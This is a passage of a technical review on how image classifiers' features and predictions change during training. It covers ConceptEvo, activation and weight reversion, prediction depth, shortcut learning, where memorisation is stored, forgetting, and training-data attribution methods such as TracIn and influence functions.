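Hidden layers also bring back the problem that a probe can read information the network doesn't use. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied a language model doing addition at successive stages of its training. Simple probes recovered the carried digit equally well at the two stages tested. But when Dalton replaced activations to switch the carry in 64 new pairs of problems, the model never gave the complete answer that the switch should have produced. Determining how much a feature counts in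 a hidden layer requires an intervention, whereas in the last layer of an image classifier the weight is enough.

### ConceptEvo: one map for many checkpoints

*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* presents ConceptEvo, a method that both follows neurons through training and estimates how much their changes matter to a class. To compare neurons from different checkpoints, or even different networks, it puts them all on one map:

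1. Take a fully trained network, such as VGG19, and find the ten images that activate each neuron most.
2. Give each neuron a position, a list of 30 numbers. Adjust the positions so that neurons with top images in common move together and randomly paired neurons move apart. Methods that place related words near each other work in the same way.
3. Give each image a position too, chosen so that the average position of a neuron's top images is close to the neuron's own.
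4. For a neuron from any other checkpoint or network, find its top images and average their positions.

A neuron that moves to a different area of the map has changed what it detects. Only the last step needs repeating for a new checkpoint. That step took about an hour on a tenth of ImageNet, less than the 1.56 hours that one epoch of training took for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. However, the method uses only the most extreme activations, so a list of ten images probably leaves out an old car that activates a neuron moderately, which a full activation profile would include.

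The researchers recruited 260 participants online to test whether the map makes sense to people. Each task showed six neurons, each represented by nine image patches. Five neurons came from one area of the map and the sixth was a random intruder. Participants picked the neurons that seemed to belong together, without knowing there might be an intruder. Their choices separated group members from intruders with an AUC of 0.90 for neurons from the base network and 0.86 for neurons from different networks and epochs. So the map groups neurons in a way people recognise, at least when they judge by the patches that activate the neurons most. The study didn't test whether a neuron's move affected a prediction.

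The map also showed some failures of training. In a VGG16 with too high a learning rate, the neurons' positions bunched together before accuracy reached zero, and almost all the neurons in the last convolutional layer came to respond to backgrounds. The paper reports that concepts change more slowly in overfitted networks, which do much better on their training images than on new ones. The difference was clear in VGG16 during one stretch of training, when the overfitted network's neurons moved about 39% less on the map than those in the well-trained version. For ConvNeXt, the differences were only about 1% and 5%.

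### From one image to a class average, and what gets lost

ConceptEvo estimates the importance of a neuron's change separately for each image. Let $Z_t(x)$ be a layer's activations for image $x$ at epoch $t$, and $f_{t,c}$ the rest of the network at that epoch, from the layer to the logit of class $c$. Let $\Delta Z_n(x)$ be the change in neuron $n$'s activations by a later epoch, with zeros for all other neurons. The estimate is a directional derivative:

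$$S_n(x) = \nabla f_{t,c}\bigl(Z_t(x)\bigr) \cdot \Delta Z_n(x).$$

It measures how fast the logit would rise if the layer's activations started moving in the direction in which neuron $n$ later changed. The class score is then the share of the class's images for which the estimate is positive:

$$I_n = \frac{\text{number of images in class } c \text{ with } S_n(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in class } c}.$$

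In a VGG16, a neuron that went from detecting orange circles to detecting hands scored 0.92 for the class "bow tie". Many of the other important changes for this class were also towards detecting hands, necks and faces. This surprised the researchers, who checked the images and found that over 70% showed a person wearing the bow tie. The network may therefore be relying partly on the person to recognize bow ties. Comparing the estimates for bow ties on people with those for bow ties on their own could test this, but the class score combines the two.

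Averaging over a class hides how a neuron's change affects individual images. In a class of 100 cars, the change might raise the Auto logit by 0.1 for 95 of them and lower it by 3.0 for five antiques, which the model then classifies as trucks. The score would still be 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The score also ignores the size of each effect, so a gain of 0.001 counts as much as a gain of 5. ConceptEvo already computes $S_n(x)$ for each image, so keeping the individual values and comparing them with each image's class trajectory would need little extra work.

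Even without the averaging, the estimate would be misleading for the invented car. Applied to its Auto-minus-Truck score, it gives the change in activation times the early weight:

| Feature | First-order estimate | Exact total |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0 | −0.40 |
| Modern body | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Boxy body | −0.20 | −1.60 |
| Sum | −0.36 | −2.05 |

The estimate gives the modern and boxy features nearly equal contributions, although one had almost no net effect and the other caused most of the fall. It leaves out the effect of changed weights. In earlier layers it also misses curvature, because the gradient describes only the first small step and the real change may be large. For example, a neuron might raise the logit at first, then lower it once another unit switches on.

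The loss, unlike the logits, is a curved function of the last layer's activations. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that when the output layer stays fixed, the change in the logits follows exactly from the change in activations, but the change in the loss needs a second-order term. With only two classes, the invented car's loss rises by 1.22. The gradient alone predicts a rise of 0.73, and adding the second-order term brings the prediction to 1.21.

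A simple check is to compare the sum of the contributions with the real change. *Delta-Audit* (2025) uses the gap between the two as one of its standard measures for comparing two versions of a model. It subtracts the old version's attributions from the new one's, adds up the differences, and reports how far the sum is, on average, from the change in the output. For the first-order estimate above, the gap is 1.69 out of 2.05.

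### Putting old activations back

The developers of ConceptEvo tested their importance scores by undoing the changes. They chose epochs at which training accuracy was close to 25%, 50% and 75%, which for VGG16 were epochs 5, 21 and 207, and did the following for 100 random ImageNet classes:

1. Take 128 images of the class and score every neuron's change between two of these epochs.
2. Rank the neurons in each layer and divide them into four equal groups.
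3. Run the images through the later network, but replace one group's activations with those from the earlier epoch.
4. Record the drop in accuracy and average it over the layers.

They repeated this five times with new samples and also tested InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt. Reverting the top quarter of neurons reduced accuracy most. Reverting a random quarter had an effect between those of the second and third quarters, about where an average group should fall, so the ranking is better than chance. Reverting the bottom quarter sometimes improved accuracy, perhaps because those changes served other classes. The same pattern appeared on test images.

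The test supports the ranking of large groups of neurons for whole classes, but it doesn't establish that any particular neuron changed the class of any particular image. It also misses the effect of the weight change on the feature's original activation. Reverting an activation measures the change in activation times the *late* weight, whereas the directional derivative uses the early weight. For the boxy feature, reverting gives −0.90, compared with −0.20 for the derivative and −1.60 for the exact total. Reverting its activation in the late network would raise the car's score only to −0.55, so the car would remain a Truck. Setting the feature to zero would raise the score to 0.35 and make it an Auto.

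A drop in accuracy after a reversion can also be an artefact. Suppose two channels swap roles during training, so that the first now detects wheels, which the second used to detect, and the next layer swaps its weights to match. The network's output is unchanged, and it has learned nothing. But if we put the old activations back, the late network's weights treat the first channel as the wheel detector when it again carries whatever it used to detect. Accuracy falls, which makes the swap look like important learning.

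Mixing activations can create impossible states even within a single network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Two images on the edge of the disc have activations $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$, measured from the centre. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, $1.41r$ from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention in language models, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, pushed activations away from their natural range.

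This is sometimes harmless, for example when the later layers ignore the direction in which the activations have moved. But an unnatural state can set off a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, and the output may then confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues argue that the harm depends on the claim. If the claim is that the boxy feature moved the car to Truck, the car should return to Auto after the reversion because the truck evidence went away, not because the mixed activations happened to land on the Auto side.

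One control is to apply the same reversion to old cars whose class never changed. If their scores shift just as much, the mismatch between checkpoints is probably responsible for the shift. Reverting across a short interval also helps, because activations and later layers from neighbouring epochs are likely to fit together better.

### Rewinding weights instead

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) had already tried reverting a layer's weights in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, where they reset one layer of a trained network at a time to an earlier checkpoint. Resetting certain critical layers to their initial random weights ruined the network, but resetting others, which they call ambient, had almost no effect. In a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10, resetting one typical block raised the error rate only from 8.54% to 8.74%. However, resetting all the ambient layers together made the network perform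 badly. As with the activations and weights in the invented car example, reverting one thing at a time can miss an effect that needs several changes at once.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks memorise wrong labels in particular layers. They gave 10% of the training images random false labels and trained for 50 epochs. They then rewound one layer at a time, resetting it to its weights from an earlier epoch, and measured accuracy separately on clean and mislabelled images. The networks learned most of the false labels late, with accuracy on them below 20% until epoch 30. If the memorisation had happened in one layer, rewinding that layer to before epoch 30 should have undone it. Rewinding a single layer generally didn't undo it, and rewinding the final layers had little effect.

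To avoid some of the mismatch, they also reset a layer to its initial weights and retrained it on only the clean images, with every other layer frozen. For most layers, the network went back to giving the mislabelled images their false labels nearly 100% of the time, although the reset layer had not been trained on those images with those labels. The other layers evidently held enough information to restore the false answers. So a late change in an image's predicted class may not be caused by any single layer, and an attribution to one layer deserves suspicion. However, these results are averages over groups of images, and individual images could differ.

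### Importance histories for single examples

A more recent approach keeps the individual examples but gives up the exact sum. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability From Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, computed attributions for each example at many checkpoints and grouped those that rose and fell together. The models they studied predict whether an immune receptor will bind to its target. T cells carry these receptors (TCRs), which are made of two chains, alpha and beta, and recognise a short piece of protein, the epitope, held by a molecule called MHC. The models make their predictions from the sequences of these parts.

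The method has four steps:

1. At each checkpoint, use an attribution method to give every position in every input sequence an importance between 0 and 1.
2. Join a position's values into an importance trajectory, and divide it by its sum so that trajectories of different sizes become comparable.
3. Cluster the trajectories with K-means, which groups similar curves together.
4. Describe each cluster by what its positions do in the real molecule, such as touching the epitope, using 388 structures that laboratories have worked out.

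Li and colleagues applied this to four models and report a conflict between the two chains in those without MHC information. For one of these models, TULIP, they measured how well the attributions identified the positions closest to the binding partner. The scores for the two chains rose and fell together over training when the model had MHC information (correlation 0.68), but were almost uncorrelated without it (about 0.06). For one receptor that recognises a common virus, importance moved in opposite directions on the two chains from epoch 0 to 18. They suggest that a model without MHC information has to infer it indirectly, and relies on one chain to do so.

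"Conflict" seems too strong a word for a correlation of 0.06, which means the two scores were nearly unrelated. A conflict throughout training would give a clearly negative correlation, and Li and colleagues describe opposing trends mainly in the early stages. The supposed conflict also did not make the predictions worse. TULIP's AUC on its original test data was 0.736 without MHC information and 0.710 with it.

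The clusters looked similar across three random seeds for the two models they checked. But changing the attribution method could change the explanation for both TULIP and another model, MixTCRpred. So they choose the method that best suits each model's architecture. That is reasonable, but it means a jump in a trajectory may come from the attribution method and not from anything the model learned.

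The trajectories also can't explain a change of class as they stand, because they follow parts of the input instead of internal features, and scaling every value to between 0 and 1 removes the signs and sizes needed to add the values up. The clustering would work poorly on photographs, where the same pixel may show a wheel in one picture and sky in the next. A version for the old cars could follow each feature's signed contribution to the Auto-minus-Truck score at each checkpoint. The contributions would add up to the score, and clustering the cars by them would show whether those that moved to Truck together did so through the same feature.

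## Feature-based explanations of late learning and forgetting

Dividing the change in a car's score among its features shows which feature changed the prediction to Truck, but not why the network learned that feature when it did. There are five common explanations for why a network learns an image late or keeps forgetting it. One involves a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the class. For example, if most pictures of the digit 3 are red, redness is a shortcut and the shape of the 3 is the core feature.

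| Explanation | Expected trajectory | Expected change in features |
|---|---|---|
| The image depends on a rare feature | Wrong or unsteady for many epochs, then right | A feature that few other images share grows slowly |
| It shares features with another class | Switches between the same two classes | The shared feature stays active, but its weight shifts between the classes |
| A shortcut points to the wrong class | Wrong from early on, right late or never | The shortcut appears first, and the core feature has to outweigh it |
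| The label is wrong | First the class in the picture, later the given label | Features of the visible class stay active, and something specific to the image overrides them |
| The network memorises the image | Right only late, and wrong if left out of training | No feature shared with other images accounts for the gain |

These predictions follow from how each cause would work, and experiments have tested only some of the predictions. The causes also overlap, because a network can fit a random wrong label only by memorising it, and it may have to memorise a rare image too.

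The usual definition of memorisation compares networks trained with and without the image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, give it as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}].$$

If 95% of networks trained on an image of an old car classify it correctly, but only 30% of those trained without it do, the image's memorisation score is 0.65. Wei and colleagues think that memorisation happens at the level of features, and that researchers study it in individual examples because features are hard to interpret.

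Neither a wrong label nor memorisation fits what happened to the antique cars, because both would have moved the network's predictions towards the given label, Auto. Features that the cars share with trucks would fit better, but so would an early shortcut that later lost its influence.

### The layer at which a class becomes readable

An early attempt to connect an image's history to the inside of the network was prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, define like this:

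1. Run the training images through the finished network and save their activations after each layer.
2. At each layer, find the 30 training images whose activations are closest to those of the chosen image, and let their labels vote.
3. Find the earliest layer from which this vote and all later ones agree with the network's final prediction.

If the votes from the input onwards are Truck, Auto, Truck, Auto, Auto and the network answers Auto, the prediction depth is 3, counting the input as 0. On average, the network learned images with a small prediction depth early in training.

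Baldock and colleagues also gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training images random labels. The network at first put many of these images in their original classes, then switched to the false labels. The votes also changed from the original classes to the false labels between the early layers and the late ones. This matches the trajectory in the table for a wrong label.

An image's depth can differ depending on whether the network trained on it. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of CIFAR-10, and compared the two depths. Their examples come from the class "bird":

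| | Shallow when trained on | Deep when trained on |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow when held out** | Easy: small garden birds | Looks like another class: birds flying against a blue background, which resemble aeroplanes |
| **Deep when held out** | Ambiguous unless the label is given: ostriches | Ambiguous: unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

This separates more causes than a single difficulty score, but it doesn't identify any features. Mislabelled images end up in the same cell as images of birds against blue sky, which the network may be classifying by a shortcut.

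For the 100 images most typical of the ostrich group, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time, compared with 25% for the full network. Some of this gain comes from how the images were selected, because the selection favoured images whose early layers agreed with their label. It also used each image's depth when trained on, which requires the label. The same group therefore couldn't be picked out among new, unlabelled images, so the result doesn't offer an easy way to improve a classifier.

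### Shortcuts that show up in the first epochs

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to look for shortcuts. They argue that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the core feature. To test this, they built a two-class dataset in which each image showed one small picture above another. Both pictures always matched the label during training, and the bottom one counted as the core feature. They then tested a ResNet-18 on images with the top half blanked out.

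| Top half (shortcut) | Bottom half (core) | Mean depth, top / bottom | Accuracy with both | Accuracy with bottom only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Clothing | 6.8 / 3.9 | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 2.2 / 3.9 | 99.95% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Japanese characters | 6.8 / 5.0 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| MNIST digits | Japanese characters | 2.2 / 5.0 | 99.97% | 50.5% |

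The network used the bottom half of the image when the top half held a harder picture, but when the top half held easy digits, it did no better than guessing once they were gone. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images was nearly perfect in every case, so it did not show which half the network relied on.

In another test, images from ten classes of Japanese characters had a white patch in a different position for each class. A network trained on these images got about 8% of the original characters right, compared with about 98% for a network trained without patches. The patches reduced the mean prediction depth from about 5 to 1.

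The same thing can happen with real data. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect the condition in a public X-ray dataset. It separated sick from healthy patients with an AUC of 0.94 when the sick patients had drains, but only 0.74 when they didn't. After one epoch, many images already had a prediction depth of 4 or 40 in a network of 121 layers. Depths this low were suspicious because the diagnosis is difficult even for radiologists.

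The depths didn't identify the drain, so Murali and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map of the parts of an image that raise a class's score. It showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. Shallow depths alone would not have been enough to reveal the problem, since MNIST digits also have them and that task really is easy. The method therefore requires someone who knows how hard the task should be, and a second tool to find the feature.

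This also means that a list of the hardest images may be the wrong place to look for shortcuts. Images with a helpful shortcut are easy, so they sit at the bottom of the list. The top would contain the exceptions, such as images of patients without drains.

### Simple features and the order of learning

It is hard to say how much simpler one image feature is than another, so *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses strings of +1s and −1s instead of images. The label depends on a core function of some positions, and a simpler function of other positions acts as the shortcut. The two functions agree with probability $\lambda$, usually 0.9.

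They used two types of function. A parity function multiplies $d$ values together, so a network gets little help from learning only some of them. A staircase function is the sign of

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d,$$

with zero counted as positive. For $(1,-1,-1)$ the sum is $1-1+1=1$, so the answer is +1. Here each term builds on the one before, and the network learned the short terms first.

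The shortcut slowed the learning of the core function, especially when the shortcut was simple or agreed with the label very often. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the network still eventually learned the core function perfectly when given an unlimited supply of new examples. It used separate groups of neurons for the two functions. The shortcut neurons mostly kept responding to the shortcut after the network learned the core function, and their last-layer weights stayed fairly stable.

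The network should therefore misclassify an image with a misleading shortcut at first and classify it correctly only late in training, while still relying on the shortcut. In the split from the previous section, the shortcut's negative contribution would stay about the same while the core feature's positive contribution grew. If the shortcut's contribution shrank instead, that would suggest a different cause.

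Qiu and colleagues also found that a network doesn't always learn the shortcut before it starts on the core feature. With staircase functions, it learned parts of both at the same time. Several methods for correcting shortcuts assume that whatever a network learns first is the shortcut, and they can fail completely when it learns both together. An early correct answer on its own is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues report similar learning curves for coloured digits, for birds on matching backgrounds, and for CIFAR-10 cars and trucks joined to the digits 0 and 1.

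A feature is "simple" here if a particular network learns it easily, whether or not it predicts the label well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network, and reports that deeper networks favour shortcuts more. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that, in images where texture matters most, networks relied on a few broad patterns even though the many fine ones predicted the class better. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that, on Qiu and colleagues' data, networks trained with the common optimiser Adam made more use of the core features, while those trained with plain gradient descent relied heavily on the shortcut. Changing the optimiser could therefore change which images a network learns late.

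A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a digit that almost always matched the class into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on these photographs misclassified 25.3% of test photographs with random digits, compared with 4.3% for one trained with random digits. Training on bird pictures with matching backgrounds raised the error from 2.1% to 18.2%.

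To find out which layers were responsible, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained pairs of networks that shared some layers and learned the others from different versions of the data. When only the last layer of the ResNet-18 learned from photographs with random digits, about three quarters of the extra error disappeared. The earlier layers had evidently learned most of what was needed to recognise the objects, but the last layer normally gave it too little weight. They call the remaining loss "core feature forgetting". The term is a little misleading, because they compared two networks and didn't follow one network losing a feature over time.

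Some networks do not have the core features ready to use. In earlier work, networks given a digit joined to a CIFAR-10 photograph did not use the photograph. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds with a method that encourages them to learn different features. Probes recovered substantially more about the photograph from the later networks' middle layers than from the earlier networks'.

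### Where a network stores a memorised image

Prediction depth measures where an answer becomes readable, which is not necessarily where the network stores the information behind it. Baldock and colleagues took their prediction-depth results to support a popular view that early layers generalise and late layers memorise. But when Maini and colleagues rewound and retrained individual layers in 2023, they generally found no single layer that held the false labels.

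For each of 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, they then repeatedly switched off the channel that mattered most to that image until the predicted class changed. This took 5.1 channels on average for the mislabelled images and 15.7 for the correctly labelled ones. The channels were spread similarly across several layers for both groups, but switching off those behind a mislabelled image did less damage to the network's other predictions. These results roughly match the table's prediction for memorisation. The number of channels switched off also identified mislabelled images with an AUC of 0.89, slightly below that of second-split forgetting time.

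The gradients help explain why such images are unstable. Mislabelled images made up 10% of the data but contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as all the other images combined. While the network was learning the false labels, the two groups also pulled the weights in nearly opposite directions.

Maini and colleagues also used training to confine memorisation to chosen channels. In each layer, they kept some channels always active and reserved a few others for each image, active only when the network trained on that image. Switching off the reserved channels after training cut accuracy on the false labels from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and many of the newly misclassified images were unusual or ambiguous. Test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. An ordinary network may not confine memorisation to particular channels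 by itself.

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on how one looks. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, used the Fisher information, which measures how much a network's output probabilities change when its weights move slightly in a given direction. It is an average over $N$ images,

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i,$$

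so a direction that matters to only one image almost vanishes, while one that many images share stays large. They kept only the part of a layer's weights that lay along the strongest directions.

They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 to force a ResNet-20 to memorise. When only about 45 directions were kept in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the photographs from the noise images in this way. This is almost the reverse of the claim that late layers memorise, although the result concerns what can be separated, not where everything is stored.

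In a second test, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. Keeping only the strongest directions returned some of these photographs to their true classes. In one late layer, this worked clearly only when they computed the directions from correctly labelled images, which in practice requires knowing which labels to trust.

*Finding DoRI* (2025) similarly warns that a memorised picture's apparent location in particular layers of an image generator is an illusion. It reports that very different patterns of activation could lead to the same memorised picture.

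Memorised images also affect one another. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. Twenty networks with different starting weights ended up agreeing on the training images but not on new ones. The number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ images followed

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

For random labels, $a$ was 34.7 and $b$ about 75,000. That gives about 59 epochs for 3,125 images but only 36 for 50,000, so each image needed fewer repetitions in the larger set. $b$ may reflect initial training that the network needs regardless of dataset size, which a larger set spreads over more images. $b$ was nearly the same for true labels and for random pixels. Attri and Guth didn't identify the mechanism, but their result means that when a network memorises an image depends partly on the rest of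 the dataset.

### Forgetting as a change in features and their readers

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, study what happens to features when a network learns one task and then another. They describe each feature by a vector $\phi_i$, whose direction and length show how a layer represents it. Later parts of the network act as readers that try to recover the feature's activation. Forgetting can then happen in three ways:

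- **Overlap:** the vector turns towards those of other features, and they interfere with it.
- **Fading:** the vector gets shorter, so the feature is weaker.
- **Misalignment:** the vector changes but its reader doesn't, so the reader picks up the wrong signal.

The first two can reduce a feature's allocated capacity, a measure of how cleanly the layer represents it:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}.$$

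Suppose the feature for upright fronts has the vector $(1,0)$ and the feature for wheels has the vector $(0.6,0.8)$. The capacity of the first feature is $1/(1+0.36)=0.74$. If its vector shrinks to $(0.5,0)$, its capacity falls to 0.41. If the two vectors were at right angles, its capacity would be 1 at either length. If the only problem is misalignment, the information is still there, and retraining the reader can recover it.

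Their simplified model has known feature activations $f_i(x)$ and one reader $w$, which gives the output $\hat y = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w\cdot\phi_i)$. Training on squared error changes a feature's vector by

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(x)\,(\hat y - y)\bigr]\,w.$$

A feature that is inactive throughout the new task has $f_i(x)=0$, so this update does not change it. That is the best case, although the feature can still fade under weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly. The worst case is a feature that is active in both tasks but supports opposite answers in them.

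Masip and colleagues trained the model on five artificial tasks in a row. Forgetting was worst when all the features were active in every task but each task needed different ones. More readers and more layers also made forgetting worse.

For a practical test, they split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained a vision transformer on them in sequence, with a separate output layer for each task. They tracked the features with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell. In the layer before the output, overlap stayed fairly stable, but the vectors of the most important features got shorter. The two earlier layers they examined gained capacity instead.

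Masip and colleagues checked for misalignment by building new readers from the changed feature vectors. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only slightly for the others, so they conclude that fading was the main cause. However, if the crosscoder missed an important feature, the new readers would miss it too, even if the network still had it. Retraining the output layers on the old images would be a more direct check. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they used four training runs and didn't test how much the findings depend on the crosscoder. Overlap was greater when all the classes shared one output layer.

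None of this directly explains why one car moves between Auto and Truck within a single task. In the transformer experiment, the network never trained on the old images again, and the forgetting affected whole tasks. In ordinary training, the network sees each training car again every epoch, which pushes the weights back towards predicting Auto. This may be why Daga and Ramu found that networks usually relearn forgotten images quickly. Second-split forgetting falls between these two cases because the network no longer trains on the image but still trains on others of its class.

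The update rule does partly apply here. Masip and colleagues extend it to a shared output layer, where images of new classes lower the scores of old ones through any features that they activate. Trucks could do the same to an old car. Each truck with an upright front trains the network not to count that feature as support for Auto, and only one of the 500 batches in an epoch contains the car to counteract this. Measurements at the checkpoints on either side of the switch could then test whether the car's feature faded, overlapped with another or lost its reader. The finding that fading dominates can't be assumed to apply, because it comes from tasks that the network never saw again.

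## Tracing a feature back to the training examples that formed it

Suppose the arithmetic shows that a boxy-body feature changed the network's prediction for the old car to Truck. We then want to know which training images gave the network that feature, or made it count so heavily towards Truck. Images of trucks with tall, upright fronts are the obvious candidates, but all the other training images changed the same weights too. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to something a network has learned.

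### The effect of one training step

Let $Q(\theta)$ be any number that depends smoothly on the weights, such as the old car's loss. A training step on one example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$. If the step is small, the change in $Q$ is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights:

$$\Delta Q \approx \nabla Q \cdot (\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t) = -\eta\,\nabla Q \cdot \nabla L(z).$$

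For example, suppose a network has two weights, with $\nabla Q = (3,-1)$ and $\nabla L(z) = (-2,1)$. The dot product is $-7$, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the step raises $Q$ by about 0.07.

If $Q$ is the loss on a test example, adding up these products over the checkpoints gives TracIn, a method from 2020. TracIn drops the minus sign, so a positive score means that the training example reduced the test loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate.

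A training image of a truck can raise the loss on the old car for many reasons, including a similar road in the background. If we replace the loss with $h_j$, the activation of the boxy feature on the old car, the score instead estimates how much a training image strengthened the network's response to boxiness in this picture, whether or not that changed the predicted class.

The activation is only part of the story, though. In the invented example, the boxy feature's contribution fell by 1.60, and 1.05 of that came from its weight. To trace both parts, set $Q = h_j w_j$, which gives

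$$\nabla(h_j w_j) = w_j\nabla h_j + h_j\nabla w_j.$$

The second term is easy to calculate for the last layer. With only two classes, a training step on a truck $z$ changes the feature's Auto-minus-Truck weight by $-2\eta(1-p)\,h_j(z)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to Truck. A truck with a boxy activation of 2 and a probability of 0.6 lowers the weight by 0.016. At a probability of 0.99, the same truck lowers the weight by only 0.0004. Boxy trucks that the network hasn't yet learned therefore lower the weight most. A car with the same activation and a probability of 0.6 for Auto raises the weight by 0.016. The total fall of 0.7 in the example would take about 44 more steps of this size towards Truck than towards Auto.

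### Influence functions and what they assume

Influence functions start from a different question: how would the finished network change if one training example counted slightly more? If the example's loss gets an extra weight $\varepsilon$ and training settles into its new minimum, then

$$\frac{dQ}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla Q^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

This is the one-step formula with $H^{-1}$ in place of the learning rate. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the minimum. Its inverse lets the weights move furthest in directions where the loss is flattest. Removing one of the $n$ training examples corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$.

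The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse. Barez and colleagues note that neither assumption usually holds for a neural network, and that the original formula performs poorly in practice. A common fix is to look for weights that respond to the extra emphasis on $z$ but stay close to the current weights and predictions. This replaces $H$ with a related matrix that always has an inverse, and it doesn't require training to have finished.

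The matrix is still far too large to compute. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix has a trillion entries. An approximation called K-FAC treats the layers separately and replaces each block with two smaller matrices, which have 2 million entries in total for this layer. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects the scale of the result.

Other methods rely on retraining. Datamodels trains many networks on random subsets of the data and fits a linear function that predicts a network's output from which examples were in its subset. TRAK needs less computation. It treats the trained network as approximately linear, compresses the gradients with random projections, and averages the estimates over a few networks.

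For the old car, the one-step score has an advantage over an influence function computed at the end of training because it can be limited to the epochs in which the car moved to Truck. The training examples that form a feature during those epochs may differ from the ones that sustain it later.

### Adding up the updates in one layer

An early direct attempt to connect internal representations to training came from Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*. They save every update to the weights. Since a layer's final weight matrix $W$ is the sum of its updates $\Delta^{(t)}$ (plus the random starting weights, which they leave out), its response to an image is also a sum:

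$$W a = \sum_t \Delta^{(t)} a,$$

where $a$ is the input that the layer receives for that image. They score each update by how far its term points in the same direction as the whole response. Adding up an example's scores over all epochs gives its total influence.

Apart from the starting weights, the sum is exact, unlike the gradient methods. But it uses the input $a$ from the finished network, so it doesn't count how training images shaped $a$ through earlier layers. If a truck image trained an early layer to detect vertical edges, and a later layer used those edges to build the boxy feature, the later layer's sum would omit the image's contribution through the early layer.

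Another problem is that ordinary batches mix examples from all the classes into one update. Pfahler and Morik therefore computed the loss for each update from images of one class only. Each batch of 128 also included 40 images spread over all ten classes, which kept batch normalisation working but did not count towards the loss. They could then credit each update to a class, but had to share the credit equally among the images in a batch.

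A VGG-16 trained this way on CIFAR-10 for 35 epochs reached 82% test accuracy. For one truck image, the most influential training images in the 4th layer showed very similar trucks, photographed from an angle. Cars had a strong influence in the 10th layer, and the most influential images in the 13th included trucks from many angles. Cars and trucks often influenced each other in the middle layers, as did planes and birds. This fits the idea that an old car and a truck share features, but each score describes a whole layer and doesn't identify which features are shared.

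Some later layers gave confusing lists of images from many classes. Pfahler and Morik traced these to large updates very early in training. Storing the 11,685 updates took 1.5 terabytes and added 453% to the training time.

They didn't retrain without the influential images, so the CIFAR-10 rankings remain untested. In a second experiment, they did test a conclusion drawn from the scores. In a network that classified graphs of interacting proteins, every class had almost the same influence on all but the last two layers, which suggested that the network gained little from its depth. A much shallower network reached 71% accuracy, about the same as the original's 71.5%.

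### Comparing losses without looking inside

In *Finding the Muses*, Nagaraj, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) propose loss-trajectory correlation, a score that takes far less compute. For each example, they record the change in loss from one epoch to the next. The score for a training example and a test example is the Pearson correlation between their two lists of changes, so it requires no gradients or features.

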